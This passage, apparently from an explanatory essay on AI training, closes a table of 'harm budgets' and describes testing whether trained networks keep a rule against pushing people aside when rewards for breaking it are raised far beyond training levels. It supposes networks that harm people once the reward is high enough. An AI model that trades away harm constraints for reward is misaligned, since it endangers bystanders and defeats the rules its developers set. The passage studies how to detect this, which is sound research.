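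| A separate budget of 0.5 in each town | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A budget of zero in every town | 0% | 0% | unknown |

No gain in training exceeded 10 points, so the zero-budget group's training is equally compatible with a robot that never breaks the rule and one that would break it for 15. The engineers could raise the gain step by step, to 20, 100 and 1,000, and record the gain at which each network first forces someone aside.

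They would also need to offer clean routes with equally high rewards. If a network ignores those too, its avoidance of the harmful route isn't evidence of a constraint, because it may simply not respond to rewards outside the range it was trained on. A network that takes the clean route for 1,000 extra points but never the harmful one behaves as if it had a side constraint, at least up to that gain. If ten networks with the same training started taking the harmful route at very different gains, the zero budget would have left that threshold largely to chance.
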